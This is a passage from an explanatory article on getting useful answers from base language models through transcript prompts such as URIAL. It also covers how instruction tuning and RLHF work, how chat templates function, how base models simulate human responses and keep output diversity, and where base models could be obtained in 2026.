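URIAL beats tuning on the first turn only for the two models in the table that Lin and colleagues had also used, and every base model trails its tuned version on the second turn. GPT-4's base model lost almost three points between the turns, which fits Karpathy's view that assistants made this way are unreliable. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-turn score with URIAL barely changed, while the tuned version gained 1.6 points. Better post-training may explain much of the wider gap.

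Extending the examples to two turns partly fixes the weak second turn. All three URIAL examples end after one answer, so nothing in the document shows how the assistant handles a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 on the second turn and from 6.95 to 7.31 on the first. Three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised the second-turn score to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained much less from the two-turn version of URIAL. Its second-turn score rose from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as its score with no examples.

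### Getting more out of a transcript prompt

Temperature greatly affects how well a base model answers. Lin and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Under the same settings, Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so much of the apparent effect of the examples had come from the settings. The base model did much worse at other temperatures, while the tuned model scored about the same throughout. With URIAL, most settings worked, but sampling at temperature 1 from the full range of tokens did not. Temperature 0 with a mild repetition penalty is a sensible starting point, and when testing a new prompt, it helps to run the bare request under the same settings for comparison.

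The sample answers need to fit their questions. With six well-matched examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When the researchers paired each answer with the next question instead, the score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it scored with no examples. If every answer in a transcript is irrelevant, the next one is likely to be irrelevant too.

The style of the answers also matters. The three-example prompt scored 6.95 with full question-and-answer pairs and 6.83 with the answers alone. With random answers, it scored 6.26 when they came from questions in the same category and 3.73 when they came from other categories. In the classification tasks of Min and colleagues, by contrast, wrong labels did little harm. Unlike a label of a word or two, an answer in a transcript sets the form of everything the assistant will write.

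In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the URIAL prompt one at a time and tested base versions of Llama 2 on 200 instructions, again with scores from 1 to 5. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.28 with only the examples. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 3.81 with the preamble and formatted labels, 2.98 with the labels alone and 2.12 with the bare request. Adding the preamble to the examples changed the average little, though it raised safety and lowered helpfulness on the two smaller models.

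Good examples are therefore worth more effort than a long description of the assistant, but adding more of them soon stops helping. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, first-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding many. Adding the best of 100 candidates as a fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. The researchers chose that example by its effect on MT-Bench, so other tasks may benefit less.

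They also fine-tuned the same base models on the examples they had used in prompts. With 3 to 30 examples, Llama-3.1-8B did better on the first turn when prompted than when fine-tuned, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more examples to match the best prompt. On the second turn, fine-tuning was consistently better, even though its examples had only one turn each. Someone who has a handful of good examples and needs only single answers can reasonably rely on a prompt.

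### Newer base models

The available tests on base models from 2025 and 2026 are much smaller. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample outputs from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models and Meta's Llama 3. The Qwen3 models wrote organised answers with numbered steps, while the Llama 3 models tended to loop or repeat the prompt. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen3's pretraining, which may have included instruction data.

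Anthropic researchers still describe the method in much the same terms as in 2021. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write that a transcript turns a base model into a "rudimentary" assistant. In their account, the assistant is a character the model has learned to write, and post-training refines that character. A prompt can only select from the characters pretraining made available.

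In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) tried a minimal transcript with a framing paragraph, two labels and no sample exchange. The user's line asked for a synonym for "bright". Four sizes of GPT-2 produced empty labels, question marks or the word "bright" itself. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is smaller than two of them, replied fluently but offered "brightness" as a synonym for "illumination". It then wrote the user's next question, which asked for the opposite of "complicated", and answered "simple". The format was right, although the first answer was wrong. Thomas counts this as a success and suspects that the size and quality of the training data made the difference.

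Years earlier, Thomas had first seen the trick work on text-davinci-003 and had mistaken that model for a base one. OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.

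## Why instruction tuning took over, and when a document prompt is still better

Most people never write a document prompt because of instruction tuning, the training that Thomas had overlooked in text-davinci-003. A tuned model answers a plain request, so the user no longer has to work out what kind of document would contain the answer.

### From demonstrations to rewards

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it in three steps:

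1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these pairs. This step is instruction tuning.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score.
3. The tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the tuned model towards responses with higher scores. Steps 2 and 3 together are RLHF.

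For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the reward model learns by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the first response scores one point higher, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. In the third step, a response y earns

r(x, y) − β × log [P_new(y | x) / P_tuned(y | x)]

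The second term, scaled by β, lowers the reward when the new model makes a response much more probable than the instruction-tuned model did. This keeps the new model from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well.

Instruction tuning already produces a model that answers, but Karpathy suggested that RLHF is worth adding because judging is easier than writing. A contractor may be unable to write a good haiku about paperclips but can easily pick the best of several.

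In the formula from the bread-and-cheese example, a document prompt changes the text x so that the model gives more weight to documents containing a poem. Instruction tuning keeps x the same and changes the weights the model gives to documents given x. After tuning, the model usually continues "write a poem" with a poem.

### Tuning against a good prompt

Ouyang and colleagues compared the tuned models with GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors liked the RLHF model best, then the instruction-tuned model, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3 least. When the models all had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred the RLHF model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to full-size plain GPT-3.

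The few-shot prompt was a reasonable attempt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best one, and the prompt with the highest reward model score was used. A longer search might have narrowed the gap. The test prompts also came from people who were already using earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When the researchers switched to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, plain GPT-3 still lost by a similar margin.

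Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had published a similar idea the year before, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They noted that GPT-3 did much worse without solved examples, and suggested one possible reason was that prompts without examples do not resemble pretraining text. They hoped that better zero-shot performance would let more people use the models, since users would no longer need to imitate that text. They rewrote more than 60 datasets as plain instructions and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them to produce FLAN. To test FLAN on a type of task, they left every dataset of that type out of the tuning.

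The instruction-tuned model FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given solved examples. But on seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its own base model on only three. Tuning helps little when the task is already a document to complete. In the FLAN experiments, tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task, but the tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024 follow all kinds of instructions.

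The choice of tuning data matters as much as the method. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data, it performed about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and worse than GPT-3 tuned on their contractors' responses. The FLAN datasets consist mainly of tasks that software can grade, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. Contractors had to write OpenAI's first instructions because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

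### How a few tokens decide an answer

Lin and colleagues, whose three-example URIAL prompt rivalled some tuned models on single questions, first measured how much tuning changes a model's predictions. They had the tuned version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in refusals or stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and the "1" that opens a numbered list, and they were concentrated near the start of the answer.

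These figures make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always given the tuned model's preceding words instead of having to produce them itself. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the two models would agree on all of the first ten only about 8% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since the early tokens differ most. Once the base model has written a second question where the tuned model wrote "Thank you for asking! The", it is continuing a different document, and the knowledge they share may never appear. This is also why writing the first words of the answer works so well in a document prompt.

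In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues asked how little training would produce the same shift. They trained Llama-2-7B on several narrow kinds of text, then gave it general requests and compared its answers with those of an instruction-tuned version. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

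| Change to the base model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained on grade-school maths | 23.7% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Trained on good responses without their requests | 43.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives the poetry model 23.7%, which is the maths model's figure in the detailed results.)

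The poetry model wrote recipes and biographies when asked, though it had been fine-tuned only on poems. The handwritten rules gradually raised the chance of ending the text, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words, but contained no information about how to answer a request.

The base model could already usually match responses to instructions. It gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than another instruction's response 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. But without tuning, it gave other continuations a higher probability than either response. The results were similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to explain the results.

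Even so, the poetry model lost about three comparisons in four. Very little training gets a model to answer, but answering well takes more.

### The chat template is a document too

When someone types a message to an assistant, the software wraps it in a chat template, which is fixed markup around each turn. In the template that Hewitt and colleagues used, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a special token ends the response. The model then continues the text from the start of the assistant's turn. The wrapped message is a transcript prompt in a format that the developers invented and trained the model on.

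The labels in an ordinary transcript prompt have to be meaningful, because the model has learned them only from pretraining text. A chat template can work even if its labels mean nothing to a reader, provided that the model has trained on it. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the words for user and assistant in their markers with the letters A and B, their conclusions did not change.

### "Base" models that have already seen chats

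Most recent "base" models were already trained on some instruction data, so TrueBase is useful for comparison. It is one of three versions of Trinity Large that Arcee AI released in January 2026. The other two are Preview, a lightly tuned chat model, and Base, which comes from the end of pretraining, after 17 trillion tokens. The full training set included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it existing material rephrased by models.

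TrueBase is still a capable model when the prompt is a suitable document. Its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, reports that it solves 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, when the prompt includes eight worked examples. Arcee recommends the model for research and further training, but warns that it may behave erratically and has had no training for safety or a conversational tone.

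In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), Arcee's head of pretraining, explains why TrueBase is unusual. When post-training mainly taught a model how to converse, a base model needed broad knowledge, and about 85% of GPT-3's training mix came from the web. Now that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason and use software, developers choose pretraining data that prepares models for this training. By Singh's reading of its technical report, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has question-and-answer and conversational examples in its pretraining mix. Singh argues that the names of the training stages no longer indicate what a model has seen, but does not think base models are useless.

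A written conversation can also be the starting point for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with no instruction tuning. Its transcript prompt began "A conversation between User and Assistant", explained that the assistant reasons before answering, specified tags for the reasoning and the answer, and ended with the question and the assistant's label. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and correct use of the tags, and training favoured the outputs that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

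The prompt matters here because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If none of the 16 outputs is correct, there is no right answer for the rules to reward. A transcript prompt that works only some of the time is enough to start this process, even though it is too unreliable for a product. R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so it was not yet a good general assistant. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and more rounds of training.

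Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how much several base models needed such a prompt. They gave each model 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether it answered or just continued the text. With no template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure" base model. The R1-Zero template helped it and the Llama model to answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, another 2025 study of this kind of training, attributes the Qwen2.5 models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining.

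Adding a template to these models can do harm. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests for two Qwen2.5-Math base models.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, with no markup between them. If so, a bare question would resemble the training data more closely than a carefully written conversation would. With a recent base model, it is therefore worth trying the plain request first, then the model's own chat template, and writing a longer document only if both do poorly.

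### Simulating people

A tuned model answers as a helpful assistant would, which is a drawback for predicting how ordinary people behave. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for the rest. The transcript contains the instructions, each string and each key press. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the participant's responses.

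Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people's responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Both are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. The difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, as the base models improved. Tuned models guessed the most common response less often than base models did, so overconfidence in that response alone doesn't explain the difference.

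Binz and colleagues preceded the transcript with an interview that gave the participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts, but this barely changed the predictions of either kind of model. One reason, according to Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, is that millions of different people fit any short list of traits. They recommend using a long life story or a sample of the person's own conversation instead.

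Kang and colleagues gave seven pairs of base and tuned models the start of real conversations and had them write the person's next message. The base models predicted human messages about as well as they predicted their own output. The tuned models assigned very high probability to their own output and were much worse at predicting what people wrote. But the base models sometimes went off topic, and over long conversations they could drift from the person's goal. The best results came from having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without editing it.

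Post-training can make a model better at predicting human behavior. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, and it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on new tasks (d = 0.28). Where suitable human data exists, fine-tuning on it is probably better than using a prompt alone.

For surveys, the prompt needs little more than a clear place for the answer. *Using Base Models*, a guide to the survey tool QSTN, asks Qwen3-0.6B-Base how it would spend a quiet afternoon and gives four lettered options. When nothing followed the options, the model described what percentage of people chose each. When the prompt ended with "Answer: (" and generation stopped at the closing bracket, it answered A. The guide then reads the probabilities directly: 66% for A (reading a book), 23% for a walk, 5% for cooking and 6%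 for music. These are more informative than one sampled letter. But A was also the first option, so a real survey should repeat the question with the options in a different order.

### Getting varied output

Karpathy said in 2023 that base models were still better for producing more items like those in a list. In his example, a base model continued a list of seven Pokémon names with many new ones. He noted that tuned models "lose some entropy", meaning their outputs vary less.

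*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares output diversity across versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training. Each version wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The fully tuned chat model kept 34% of the base model's variety, and the reasoning model kept 38%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did, kept 93% on average. The reasoning model lost the most variety when it trained on examples written by just two other models, so narrow training data may matter more than reinforcement learning.

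Some of the lost variety is mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the reasoning model on 93%, yet with 16 attempts both solved nearly all the problems at least once. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct outputs. The variety did not come back when the reasoning model answered without its reasoning.

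On story prompts, the tuned models' outputs were far more alike than the base model's, but a language model acting as judge preferred them in more than 97% of comparisons. A tuned model is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one good story, while someone who needs a hundred names, or opening lines that do not all sound the same, can have a base model continue a list and discard the bad ones. A tuned model may be able to do the choosing, as it did for conversations in Kang and colleagues' work, though they did not test this on lists.

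### Where tuned models win

For ordinary assistance, the evidence favours instruction tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that even with a good transcript prompt, a base model does much worse than a tuned one on follow-up questions.

Agents, which carry out tasks by running software, need still more from post-training. An agent has to issue each command in an exact format, read the output and decide what to do next, often for hours. The chat version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.2 million examples that included such commands, and Singh describes how reinforcement learning inside a software environment teaches a model to work there. A short document prompt can show a model the format of a command, but it can't replace this training.

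### Finding a base model in late 2026

Access to base models has become harder, at least through commercial services. In 2023 OpenAI labelled its text-completion interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models there. It replaced the GPT-3 base models with babbage-002 and davinci-002. Both were due to close on 28 September 2026, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party list. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October for customers' fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's November list of upcoming closures includes neither model, which is consistent with both having already closed.

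Open models are the main alternative. Anyone can download TrueBase under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but with 398 billion parameters it needs a lot of hardware, and it handles only 8,192 tokens at once. Small models such as Qwen3-0.6B-Base need far less hardware. The choice of large base models is shrinking. Binz and colleagues note that Alibaba has not released base versions of the largest models in its latest Qwen generations.

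Hosted services are less certain. OpenRouter's page *Llama 3.1 405B (base)* was still online in September 2026 but showed no provider or price. *Getting Started with Base Models*, an undated hobbyist guide, names Hyperbolic and Together as hosts and explains how to run a small model at home with the program llama.cpp. It helps to send any host a short test prompt through a text-completion interface before relying on it. A chat interface may add its own template, so the model would continue a different document from the one the user wrote.
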